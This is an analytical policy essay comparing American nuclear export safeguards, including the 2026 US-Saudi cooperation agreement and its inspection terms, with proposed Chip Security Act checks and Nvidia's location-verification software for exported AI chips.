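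GAO could not separate the effect of the 1978 Act from those of price, finance and reactor type. Officials, companies and foreign buyers told it that American policy had influenced some decisions to buy elsewhere. Twelve more countries had joined the NPT since 1978 and Spain was moving towards full-scope safeguards, but GAO could not say how much American policy had contributed. It also expected a worldwide surplus of enrichment by the mid-1980s, which would further weaken any threat to withhold American supply.

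GAO found that the controls had made no apparent difference in the most worrying cases, and it named Pakistan as the country most clearly seeking a bomb. Pakistan was working from Urenco's centrifuge designs rather than trying to divert American fuel. One of its engineers, Abdul Qadeer Khan, had taken the designs home from a Dutch company that did research for Urenco, where he had worked in the early 1970s.

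## American safeguards rights since 1980 and the 2026 Saudi agreement

American influence over other countries' fuel shrank after 1980, but the United States kept its legal rights over what it had exported and what recipients had made with it. It has more than 20 agreements for cooperation. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin 2026), a Congressional Research Service primer, lists the nine conditions that American law has set for these agreements since the 1978 Act. They include American consent to enrichment and reprocessing, an American right to demand the return of exports, and a promise of physical security. The agreements usually also provide for fallback safeguards in case IAEA inspections end.

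### Rights held in reserve and rights in use

Fallback safeguards have changed since the 1960s. Under the Philippine amendment of 1963, the American right to inspect would have revived automatically. More recent clauses, such as the one in the 1988 agreement with Japan, instead require both governments to immediately set up replacement arrangements that follow IAEA principles and give equal assurance. The governments would have to negotiate these arrangements while no inspections were taking place.

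No public record shows the United States reviving its own inspections under such a clause. It might have needed to in Taiwan and at India's Tarapur power station. Taiwan lost its place in the IAEA after Beijing took over China's seat, but the Agency kept inspecting there. The 1963 agreement covering Tarapur expired in 1993, when the station's used fuel held plutonium from decades of operation, but India negotiated a new agreement with the IAEA that kept the station under safeguards.

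The United States uses its consent rights far more often, and they also cover the storage of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Until 1988 Japan needed American consent for each shipment of used fuel to the reprocessing plants in Britain and France. A new agreement that year gave consent in advance for Japan's whole civil programme, which saved paperwork but meant the United States could no longer object to a particular shipment. South Korea's agreement lets a joint commission approve enrichment below 20 percent. The United States long opposed using that option, but President Trump dropped the objection in November 2025. The United Arab Emirates renounced enrichment and reprocessing in 2009, a commitment that American officials call the "gold standard".

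The United States is not publicly known to have formally invoked its right of return. Material has come back through negotiation instead. In 1988, after a Taiwanese scientist defected with evidence of a weapons project, the United States made Taiwan shut its research reactor and send the heavy water to America. In 2016 Japan, which had not been accused of wrongdoing, finished returning more than 500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium from one research facility.

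Recipients must also guard American material adequately, but the agreements give American officials no specific right to enter a site and check its security, so they visit only with the host government's permission.

### The 2011 audit

In 2011 Congress's auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined how well these arrangements worked. It reviewed records and interviewed officials at the Department of Energy, the NRC and the State Department, and also interviewed officials of partner countries. The public report summarised a classified one. The United States had 27 agreements at the time.

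GAO found that the United States had no complete, current inventory of its nuclear material abroad. The best available figure for highly enriched uranium came from a 1993 count that Congress had demanded. In that count, American agencies verified the location of 1,160 kilograms out of an estimated 17,500, or less than 7 percent. The estimated total amounted to about 140 to 650 significant quantities, depending on enrichment.

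The other 16,340 kilograms had not necessarily disappeared. Energy Department officials told GAO that more than 10,000 kilograms were probably in fuel from reactors in Germany, France and Japan, all under international inspection. The failure was in record-keeping, partly because the agencies had not systematically asked partners where American material was. The law does not require partners to report this, but most agreements oblige them to answer if asked. The agencies reconciled their records every year with only five partners, less than the AEC had tried to do before its inspections in 1965.

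American teams made 55 visits to check physical protection between 1994 and 2010, about three a year worldwide, and the sites met international security guidelines only about half the time. The agencies had not systematically visited the countries believed to hold the most dangerous quantities of nuclear material, or promptly revisited sites that had fallen short.

GAO wanted annual reconciliations with every partner, which the agencies generally called unnecessary. The agencies had a point about diversion, because the IAEA already counts the material in these countries. But the IAEA does not tell the United States which material is American, and its counts do not show how well the material is protected from theft.

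Some of the most dangerous material has since returned to the United States, including some from Japan, which leaves less to track. Congress has meanwhile focused on the IAEA's powers. A defence law for the 2020 fiscal year bars the President from sending Congress the required proliferation assessment for a new partner that lacks an Additional Protocol, an agreement that widens the IAEA's access. He may send it 90 days after submitting a report that explains why the deal would serve American security. The Trump administration used this exception for Saudi Arabia.

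### How the Saudi agreement came about

Saudi Arabia plans two power reactors of 1,400 megawatts each near its border with Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, and it has sought bids from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies. Its only reactor is a small Argentine-built research reactor without fuel. Saudi Arabia is a party to the NPT, and the IAEA's *INFCIRC/746* (2009) shows that it signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement in June 2005. For years, a protocol for countries with very little nuclear material exempted it from most inspections. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), it gave up that protocol in 2024.

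Talks with Washington lasted more than a decade and stalled because Saudi Arabia would not accept the Additional Protocol or renounce enrichment and reprocessing. American concern grew in 2018, when Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said that if Iran developed a bomb, "we will follow suit as soon as possible". The Trump administration dropped both demands, and in November 2025 it sent Congress the report that the defence law required.

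The American and Saudi energy ministers completed the signing on 22 July 2026. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) announced an agreement for cooperation "alongside an accompanying bilateral safeguards agreement". The cooperation is to last 30 years. On 24 August the administration sent both texts to Congress, with two classified side letters.

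### The 2026 rights beside those of the 1950s

The name of the safeguards agreement is misleading because the IAEA would do the inspecting, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that reviewed the texts and opposes the deal. In this respect the agreement resembles the trilateral agreements of the 1960s more than the power agreements that began in 1956, under which the United States sent inspectors. Unlike the trilateral agreements, it adds to inspections that the IAEA already carries out in Saudi Arabia under the NPT.

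| Subject | Japan, 1958 | Saudi Arabia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | AEC staff | IAEA staff |
| Where the rights apply | Wherever American material, or material made with it, had to be accounted for | "Covered sites", where the two countries cooperate |
| Notice | Not specified | 24 hours, or 2 hours if inspectors are already on the site |
| Frequency | Not specified | The IAEA decides, but must keep it to the minimum it needs |
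| Information | Reactor designs, operating records, reports | Use and contents of each building, imports, exports, a ten-year fuel plan |
| Measurements | The inspectors' own | Environmental samples at specific locations, and other objective measures |
| If a problem remains | The United States could suspend supply and demand return | Both governments consult the IAEA at once |

Some of the Saudi terms are much tighter. An operator can hide far less with a day's or two hours' notice than with the three weeks the AEC usually gave. The environmental samples would include surface wipes, which Israel refused to let the American team take at Dimona in 1967. Saudi Arabia must also supply its first declarations within 180 days and update them every year. The IAEA's board must approve the safeguards text, and the text must be in force, before any cooperation begins, so no reactor could arrive before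 the inspectors as reactors did in the 1950s.

The IAEA's confidentiality rules limited what Washington learned from the inspections it handed over to the agency in the 1960s, and the same would presumably apply in Saudi Arabia. The consultation clause would at least involve the United States when inspectors could not get an answer.

The weakness of these rights is that they apply only at covered sites. All conversion, enrichment, fuel fabrication and reprocessing under the cooperation agreement must take place at such a site, but work that Saudi Arabia does alone or with another supplier can take place elsewhere. The comprehensive safeguards agreement of 2005 still applies there. However, its inspections focus on nuclear material, and a workshop that builds centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, may contain no uranium.

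### What the Additional Protocol would add

The IAEA's members agreed on a model Additional Protocol in 1997, after Iraq and North Korea had pursued weapons programmes that ordinary safeguards did not catch. A state with a protocol in force must report nuclear research and relevant imports, and open its mines, uranium mills, laboratories and centrifuge factories to inspectors. The IAEA can also ask for access to undeclared places to resolve an inconsistency, and the protocol provides for sampling air, soil or water over a wide area. The Arms Control Association counts 144 states, plus Euratom, that have ratified one.

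The Saudi text contains none of these rights outside covered sites. The Arms Control Association's *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) lists the lack of access to undeclared sites first among the agreement's flaws. If a visit to a covered site leaves a question open, the governments promise to consult on how to settle it, but Saudi Arabia does not promise to allow access to another building.

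This criticism needs a small qualification, since the IAEA can already request a special inspection at an undeclared place under a comprehensive agreement. But it has hardly ever done so, and North Korea refused its request in 1993. Because the Agency uses special inspections only in a crisis, they are a poor substitute for routine access.

The Saudi safeguards agreement has much the same gap that left Dimona uncovered, because its extra rights are tied to American cooperation. Unlike Israel, Saudi Arabia has promised to declare all its nuclear material and would break the NPT by hiding some, but the problem is detecting a violation. According to the administration's assessment, the extra safeguards give added confidence against "possible diversion", which is the smaller worry in a country that might build a separate plant.

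Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, called the terms "a very satisfactory outcome" in November 2026, and diplomats told Reuters that the agency's board then approved the text. He also acknowledged that an Additional Protocol gives more access. Grossi probably knows better than anyone what his inspectors can do with these rights, but he was running for UN secretary-general and needed the United States at least to accept his candidacy, which weakens his endorsement as evidence.

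### The possible enrichment plant

The agreement does not rule out Saudi enrichment, although Trump has written that there will be "no enrichment of material". Saudi Arabia may enrich uranium that comes under the agreement if both governments consent in writing after a two-year joint study of commercial prospects, proliferation risks and whether the IAEA could safeguard a plant. Enrichment would be limited to 5 percent U-235, and the limit could be raised to 20 percent after a further study.

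The agreement promises nothing beyond this and, as the Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes, does not oblige Washington to supply sensitive technology, though it sets limits for a hypothetical plant. The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University is reassured by a clause that restricts any development or demonstration of technology during the study to the United States.

The ceiling on enrichment limits a plant's weapons potential less than it appears to. If a plant leaves 0.3 percent U-235 in its waste, uranium at 5 percent has already had about 70 percent of the separative work it needs to reach 90 percent, and uranium at 20 percent has had about 90 percent. Starting from 5 percent, one significant quantity takes roughly 1,500 further separative work units and about 530 kilograms of uranium. A plant that could fuel a single 1,000-megawatt reactor would do 100,000 units a year, so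 it could produce that quantity in under a week. This is a theoretical minimum, since operators would lose time rearranging the centrifuges, and turning the product into metal parts would take longer still. Even so, access at a day's notice would be very important at such a plant, and an annual visit would be nearly useless.

Press reports describe a "black box", a plant on Saudi soil that American companies would build and run so that Saudi staff never handled the centrifuges. This would make diversion difficult while the Americans were there. Critics fear that information would leak, since a Saudi nuclear regulator would need to know something about the plant it licensed, and that Saudi Arabia would seize the plant if relations broke down. The machines in China's enrichment plant stayed when the Soviet specialists went home, though the precedent is inexact because the Chinese had helped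 to build that plant.

The Wall Street Journal reported that if the study came out against an American-built plant, Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment by itself or with another supplier after ten years. The details may be in the classified letters. The new safeguards agreement presumably wouldn't cover such a plant, though the other supplier could ask for similar safeguards.

### Remedies

The United States would have two main ways to enforce the agreement. It could refuse to supply, because the NRC must license each export and the agreement does not guarantee any. It could also demand the return of what it had sent. The administration says the text includes every nonproliferation term in the Atomic Energy Act, which would include the right of return if Saudi Arabia explodes a nuclear device or ends IAEA safeguards.

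US law requires these agreements to let the United States demand the return of nuclear material and equipment if the partner detonates a nuclear explosive device or ends its safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Both events would come very late in a weapons program. This legal minimum does not cover, for example, a refusal to answer questions about an undeclared laboratory. The 1958 agreement with Japan went further and let the United States demand return after any breach of safeguards that Japan failed to correct. A used power reactor is also no easier to ship home now than it was in 1958.

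Refusing fuel would hurt Saudi Arabia more, at least at first, because American-designed reactors would need suitable fuel for decades and would be useless without it. But other countries now sell enrichment services, and a Saudi enrichment plant would weaken the threat further. The agreement could thus help Saudi Arabia acquire the capability that has usually made recipients less dependent on American consent.

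### The case for the deal

The administration mainly argues that Saudi Arabia will build reactors whether or not Americans are involved. Secretary of State Marco Rubio says the agreement keeps the programme out of Chinese and Russian hands. In World Nuclear News' *Saudi Arabia, USA sign nuclear agreements*, Energy Secretary Chris Wright promises that the agreements "uphold the highest standards of nuclear safety and non-proliferation". The Center on Global Energy Policy adds that a reactor sale would tie the kingdom to American rules and practices in a "hundred-year hug".

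The argument that the United States should supply Saudi Arabia so that Russia or China does not has some merit, since most safeguards since 1955 have depended on the supplier's involvement. It is weaker for enrichment than for reactors. Russia and China already cooperate with Saudi Arabia but have not supplied enrichment technology, and Russia's state company prefers to sell reactors with fuel for their lifetime. American reactor sales are not certain either. The United States signed an agreement with India in 2008 with similar commercial hopes, and no American company has sold India a reactor since.

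The United States belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 48 exporting states that share nonbinding guidelines. Since 2011, the guidelines have included the condition that a buyer of enrichment technology have an Additional Protocol in force. The Arms Control Association thinks the Saudi deal departs from the guidelines. The administration could reply that they also allow, "pending" a protocol, other suitable safeguards agreements approved by the IAEA's board. The wording permits that reading, but "pending" suggests that a protocol is on its way, and Saudi Arabia has not said that one is.

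Rubio's support for the deal conflicts with a bill he wrote with Edward Markey when he was a senator. It would have required Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol and renounce enrichment and reprocessing before any nuclear agreement.

### The critics and the conditions

The agreement's opponents include the libertarian Cato Institute and Senator John Kennedy, a Republican. Cato's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) cites an American intelligence assessment of September 2026 that Riyadh has not ruled out developing nuclear weapons, and argues that Washington is getting almost nothing in return. Kennedy called the idea that the Saudis would use the technology peacefully "an adorable thought".

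Their more general objection is about precedent. The Council on Foreign Relations asks whether the Emirates might now seek looser terms than those of 2009. American officials had a similar worry about Euratom in 1958, but Cole's "Latinatom" never appeared. Imitation is more likely now than it was then, because the Emirates border Saudi Arabia and gave up something specific that the Saudis may now get.

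Some supporters of the deal share part of this worry. Brookings' *Approving the US-Saudi nuclear deal while reducing proliferation risks* (2026) proposes approving it while reducing its dangers. Congress could pass a resolution of approval that made exports depend on an Additional Protocol, or it could set conditions in a separate law. It did something similar with China, when it made export licences depend on a nonproliferation certification. Such conditions would answer the strongest criticism without losing the reactor trade, provided Saudi Arabia still wanted it on those terms, though the kingdom's refusals over more than a decade suggest that it might not.

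### Where Congress stood in early December 2026

The agreement can take effect without a vote once Congress has had 90 days of continuous session to review it, unless a joint resolution of disapproval becomes law. The review began on 24 August and, allowing for recesses, runs to 14 December. House Democrats introduced a resolution of disapproval in September, and Markey and Jeff Merkley brought one to the Senate.

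As of 4 December the Senate had not voted. WPXI's *Trump's Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote* reported that aides in both parties expected a close result because several Republicans had doubts. If the Senate passed the resolution, the House would also have to pass it, and Trump could then veto it. Aides doubted that either party could find the votes to override a veto.

The committees had held no public hearings by the end of November, and the administration had refused requests from both parties to declassify the side letters. Merkley, who has read them, said "there's no reason they should be secret". The senators of 2026 were arguing over a finished text, whereas Pastore had objected to the Tarapur clause in 1963 while the negotiators were still writing it, and India's terms changed.

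Two things could still delay the deal after 14 December. Trump insists that Saudi Arabia first join the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel in 2020. The agreement does not mention the accords, and Saudi Arabia wants a path to Palestinian statehood before it joins. The Democrats also won both chambers of Congress in November, and the new Congress could make the agreement hard to carry out, according to *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), an analysis by AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states. Merkley and Markey have said they will keep seeking restrictions when their party takes over in January.

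## Supplier checks on exported AI chips

In early December 2026, while the Senate prepared to vote on the Saudi nuclear agreement, Congress was close to passing a law on tracking exported AI chips. Data centres use thousands of these processors to train and run AI models, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones. The United States has restricted their export to China and some other countries since 2022. Like the AEC in 1955, it faces the risk that a buyer in a permitted country may pass on what it receives.

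In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, a podcast from October 2026, the think-tank founder Nick Brown gives the usual reason for controlling chips. AI capability depends on algorithms, data and computing power, and governments can control computing power most easily because chips have a physical location, while anyone can copy an algorithm. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, made the military case in January, saying that chip exports were about "the future of military warfare", according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

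Smugglers have evaded the export controls, and one estimate is that they took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Tavenner (2026) cites the estimate in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET published a report on tracking chips that autumn.

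### The Chip Security Act

The US Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) dates from 8 May 2025, and the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) followed a week later. The House sponsors proposed a bargain similar to Eisenhower's. They wrote that if chips carried security mechanisms, Washington could relax its export controls and send more partners "streamlined and larger shipments". The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act*.

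Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a detailed version for the annual defence bill in June. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered AI chip that is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether a chip has been illegally diverted to a country under an American arms embargo, or to any other country the Secretary adds.

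Huizenga's text gives the Secretary several mechanisms to choose from:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic statements by an American or otherwise reliable company that it still controls all the chips;
- location verification, in which the chip answers a signal from a trusted server;
- any other method that gives "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

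Location verification is therefore optional. The Secretary could also require different mechanisms for different regions and buyers, much as the AEC imposed lighter requirements on research reactors than on power reactors.

In the signal method, a server at a known place sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives 2 milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. Southern China is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a reply from a chip there to a server in Kuala Lumpur would take about 20 milliseconds. Slow equipment can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not nearer, provided the reply really comes from that chip.

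Location checks based on reply times are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET figure reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). At the speed of light in fibre, a signal travels 20 miles and back in about a third of a millisecond. This accuracy is easily enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not one data centre from another in the same city.

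In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or unannounced, so a buyer could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. Rehman is a blogger who admits to having no legal background, but the AEC's usual three weeks' notice had the same weakness. Huizenga's text would allow surprise audits but not require them.

Rehman also notes that the deadline for basic mechanisms grew from 180 days in the 2025 bill to a year, and that improved mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after enactment. The March text that Rehman quotes required the final rule to make companies tell Commerce when a check could not confirm that a chip was still where it should be, but under the June amendment, the rule "may" do so but does not have to.

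By 4 December the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had approved its inclusion in the final defence package the day before. People familiar with the talks told her the bill had changed little, but the negotiators had not yet released the wording.

### Licences, large sales and rented chips

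The Commerce Department already attaches conditions to export licences. In November 2025 it approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each to G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, a Saudi company. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (Pietsch 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, was still "engaging" with the companies about those requirements, so the department may have approved the sales before settling the details. Under the Saudi nuclear agreement, by contrast, the safeguards must be in force before any cooperation begins.

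These were licences to companies, although the buyers were national champions of the two governments. The Commerce announcement mentioned no promise by either government and no right for American officials to visit. BIS can make end-use checks, which are visits to see whether a foreign buyer is using a product as its licence allows. But American law cannot by itself give an American official the right to enter a data centre in Malaysia, so a visit depends on the buyer's consent and the host government's tolerance. By contrast, an AEC inspector in Japan had a right of access under an agreement that the Japanese government had signed.

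The United States has also been willing to sell some advanced chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records showing that by 11 May 2026 Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, almost twice the number that smugglers supposedly took in two years. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia has since halted shipments of its H200, the most advanced chip it could sell there. Approving sales on this scale will make it harder for the US government to persuade a third country that 100 missing chips are an emergency.

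On 16 November 2026 Commerce issued an interim rule on remote access, because Chinese developers had been renting computing power in data centres outside China. A week later it added seven Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts American exports to them. One was Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company under investigation for allegedly smuggling chips to China. Megaspeed says it complies with export law.

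### What Nvidia has built

In December 2025 Nvidia introduced software that lets customers monitor their chips, and said it contained no "kill switch" for disabling them remotely (Wccftech, *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking*, 2025). The product, now called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available for free in May 2026 (Converge Digest, *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*, 2026).

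An open-source program on each server collects operating data and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips can prove cryptographically that they are genuine and that nobody has altered their configuration. This proof serves the same purpose as a serial number on a fuel element, but would be much harder to forge.

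Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software was at first optional for customers. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November Nvidia announced it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use it. The software is meant to establish the identity and location of their chips during BIS audits, and Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the system covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for refusing to use it. Nvidia gave no starting date.

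The announcement came three days before a Senate hearing with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, so the company had a strong reason to look cooperative. The change was still large. Commerce could get some location verification this way without waiting a year for a rule, but only from one vendor and for one class of customer.

### The six functions compared

The nuclear agreements combined several functions, and the chip controls reproduce some of them.

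| Function | Nuclear agreements | Chip equivalent | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranty | A government's promise of peaceful use and no unauthorised transfer | Licence conditions accepted by a company | Exists for licensed sales |
| Cap | Limits on the U-235 a country could hold | Number of chips in a licence | Exists for some buyers; a country-wide cap was dropped in 2025 |
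| Ledger | The AEC's record of shipments, checked against reports | A Commerce record of each chip's location and user | Proposed, but optional |
| Inspector | AEC staff, later the IAEA | BIS checks, vendor visits, location verification | Partly exists; a legal duty is close to passing |
| Return | A right to demand material and equipment back | None in the June text or Nvidia's programme | Missing |
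| Leverage | Withholding fuel | Refusing more chips, Entity List | Exists |

The guaranty is weaker because it comes from a company rather than a government. A government that broke its promise to the AEC would damage its relations with Washington, but the owners of a trading company can close it and open another. Congress also does not routinely review chip sales as it does nuclear agreements under Section 123, though Mast's bill would let it block a licence by joint resolution.

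The cap on Humain is harder to interpret than the 6-kilogram limit on Israel because AI has no critical mass that officials could use to set a safe limit. If 450,000 smuggled chips make one or two leading supercomputers, 35,000 chips make very roughly a tenth of one, though Blackwells are probably more powerful than the average smuggled chip. Israel's 1955 ceiling was 8 percent of a significant quantity, so the two caps look similar in scale. But the AEC estimated that 6 kilograms of U-235 in uranium enriched to 20 percent was not quite enough for even a small bomb, while 35,000 chips can do a great deal of useful computing.

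In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule limiting AI chip exports by country. The rule set a total limit equivalent to 50,000 advanced processors for buyers without special approval in each country outside a group of close allies, according to a summary in The FPS Review. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

A chip ledger would be easier to keep than the AEC's ledger of nuclear material because chips can be identified individually and do not turn into something else in use. Huizenga's text would let Commerce record the location and current user of every covered chip and make sellers and distributors supply the information. Rehman wants this to be compulsory. The nuclear experience also supports that, since American agencies lost track of most of the highly enriched uranium they exported, partly because they did not routinely ask partners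 where it was.

Returning chips would in some ways be more practical than returning reactors, because a server fits on a pallet, but a buyer who has smuggled chips to China no longer has them to return.

Withholding supplies also works differently for chips, because a reactor stops when its fuel runs out but a chip keeps running, so the supplier can only threaten to withhold future orders. Representative Bill Foster of Illinois, a physicist and a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, plans to propose a stronger measure next year. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), each advanced processor would need a licence to operate and would have to verify it before connecting. Such a chip would depend on its supplier much as a reactor depends on fuel. The Chip Security Act would only locate a diverted chip, not disable it, and Huizenga's text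 says it does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch.

### Counting 10,000 chips

Suppose a data centre has bought 10,000 chips and 100 are missing. An inspector picks 300 serial numbers at random from the full list and asks to see those chips. Each has a 99 percent chance of being there, so the chance that all 300 are there is about 0.99 to the power of 300, or 5 percent. The inspector has about a 95 percent chance of finding that at least one chip is missing.

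The chance of finding a gap depends heavily on the share of chips missing and very little on the size of the site. If 1 percent of a million chips were missing, 300 checks would still find a gap about 95 percent of the time. If only 10 of the 10,000 chips were missing, 300 checks would find a gap only about 26 percent of the time, and the inspector would need to check roughly 2,600 chips for a 95 percent chance.

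This weakness is tolerable because a small theft of chips does little harm by itself. A smuggling network that took 100 chips from each site would need 4,500 sites to collect 450,000, whereas a single diversion of 8 kilograms of plutonium could be enough for a bomb.

The inspector must choose which chips to check and must not announce the choice in advance. The inspector must also confirm that each chip is the one listed, because an empty casing or an older processor would pass a simple count. The cryptographic proof in the newer chips would help confirm this. If location verification worked well, Commerce could query all 10,000 chips remotely at little extra cost and inspect in person only those that did not respond.

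Some chips that had not been diverted would still fail to respond to a check because they were broken, switched off or away for repair. If 2 percent were in this state at a site with 10,000 chips, about 200 would fail to respond if none were missing, and about 300 if 100 were missing. This resembles the measurement error at a plutonium plant, where nobody can identify which grams are missing, except that the inspector would know which chips had not responded and could ask the operator to produce each one. In this respect, chips are more like reactor fuel elements, which inspectors can count one by one.

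### What the count does not show

Inspectors can confirm by a full count that the chips are in the right building, but not what they compute or for whom. The AEC could check a reactor's history by analysing its used fuel, but using a chip leaves no such residue. A chip that has spent a month training a military model looks the same as one that has spent it forecasting the weather, and its owner can delete the results or send them abroad in an afternoon.

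Checks on exported chips also have no equivalent of pursuit, the rule that extended safeguards to plutonium made from American fuel. An AI model trained on inspected chips is a file, and the Chip Security Act would not track where it goes.

One of the hosts of the ChinaTalk podcast estimates that Chinese users have remote access to the equivalent of almost a million H100s in Thailand, Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. The H100 is an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of computing power. This is about as much computing power as all the Chinese-designed chips in China provide, though he warned that such estimates are hazy. A location check would not detect this use, because the chips are all where they should be.

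Remote use creates a different gap from the one at Dimona, which American inspectors had no right to enter. With rented chips, an inspector can see every chip in the building and still miss the use that worries his government. The remote-access rule addresses this by regulating who may use the chips, and The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes a separate bill that would give Commerce explicit authority to do so. Enforcing the rule probably means checking customers' identities, which is closer to bank regulation than to nuclear inspection.

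The closest nuclear precedent is the AEC's review of experiments at research reactors, in which inspectors tried to judge whether the work was peaceful. AI customers would object strongly to a similar review, because data that reveals a forbidden use could also reveal a company's research.

In a 2025 paper on verifying international AI agreements, Baker, Kulp and colleagues identify six largely independent approaches, which rely on security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, or people, including whistleblowers. Together, these might let states confirm that large computing projects follow agreed rules without exposing their contents. Baker and colleagues stress that much of the technology has yet to be built or tested against a determined opponent. Power reactor inspection was at a similar stage in 1956, although the AEC already had written access rights.

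### Resale and ageing chips

Fuel elements had few possible buyers, mostly national laboratories or utilities, whereas servers pass through manufacturers, distributors and cloud companies, any of which may resell them. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* describes charges against three people in March 2026 over servers worth billions of dollars, and an earlier case in which the accused allegedly sent chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. Huizenga's bill covers transfers within a country as well as across borders, so it is stricter than the Euratom rule, which let members transfer American uranium to each other freely.

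Informers may help more than inspectors in such a market. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a bill, passed by the Senate in 2026, that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their information. American officials learned of Taiwan's nuclear weapons project from a scientist who defected, though chip smuggling involves more people who might talk and more money to tempt them.

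Chips also lose their importance quickly, whereas plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years. The H200 is already two generations behind the Vera Rubin chips that Nvidia now sells. Agreements on chips therefore have less need to last for decades, since a ten-year-old chip will probably not be worth checking. Delay is more serious, however, because if improved mechanisms took four years to arrive, most of the chips they were designed to protect would be old, and a chip smuggled in the meantime would already have done its most valuable work.

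### A vendor as inspector

The AEC both promoted reactor exports and inspected them, which was an awkward combination, but as a government agency it did not depend on the sales for income. Nvidia depends on its chip sales, and it would collect the location data and visit its own customers' sites. It could lose a buyer each time it reported a violation.

The Megaspeed case shows why a government could hardly rely on a chip vendor's word without being able to test it. Lau and colleagues cite a New York Times report that Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and the transfer to criminal prosecutors could equally mean that officials took the matter seriously. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang,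 lost his job for eleven days over his personal relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence suspected of working for China.

A vendor has advantages over a government office. It knows its hardware, can build verification into software that customers already want, and can reach a hundred thousand chips faster than the office could send inspectors. The vendor could keep the records and BIS could audit them, much as Euratom and the IAEA divide their work. BIS would need its own source of information for the audits, such as a separate server for location checks or visits that Nvidia did not arrange.

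### Objections and replies

Some recipients fear that a chip able to report its location could also do other things. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that the company could track or remotely shut down the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or kill switches. The Soviet Union had made a broader complaint when it called IAEA safeguards a spider's web, but the fear about chips has a firmer technical basis, because software remains after an inspector would have left and an update can change what it does.

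Nvidia's program partly addresses customers' concerns because, according to TecnoAndroid, it is read-only and they can examine its source code. But they cannot see what happens to the data in Nvidia's cloud service, and data protection law may stop some of them from sending it there. Huizenga's text would require Commerce to explain how its rules apply in countries that restrict data exports. Foreign governments would find Foster's operating licence much harder to accept, because it would give American companies, or the American government, the power to stop computers abroad.

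Chip makers objected for other reasons. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia's representatives seem to have disagreed in private. Foster said they had told him in technical talks "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), though they never put it in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed it. Nvidia's own requirement for neoclouds has since made it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. Infobae reports that CSET found signal-based checks to be the cheapest option.

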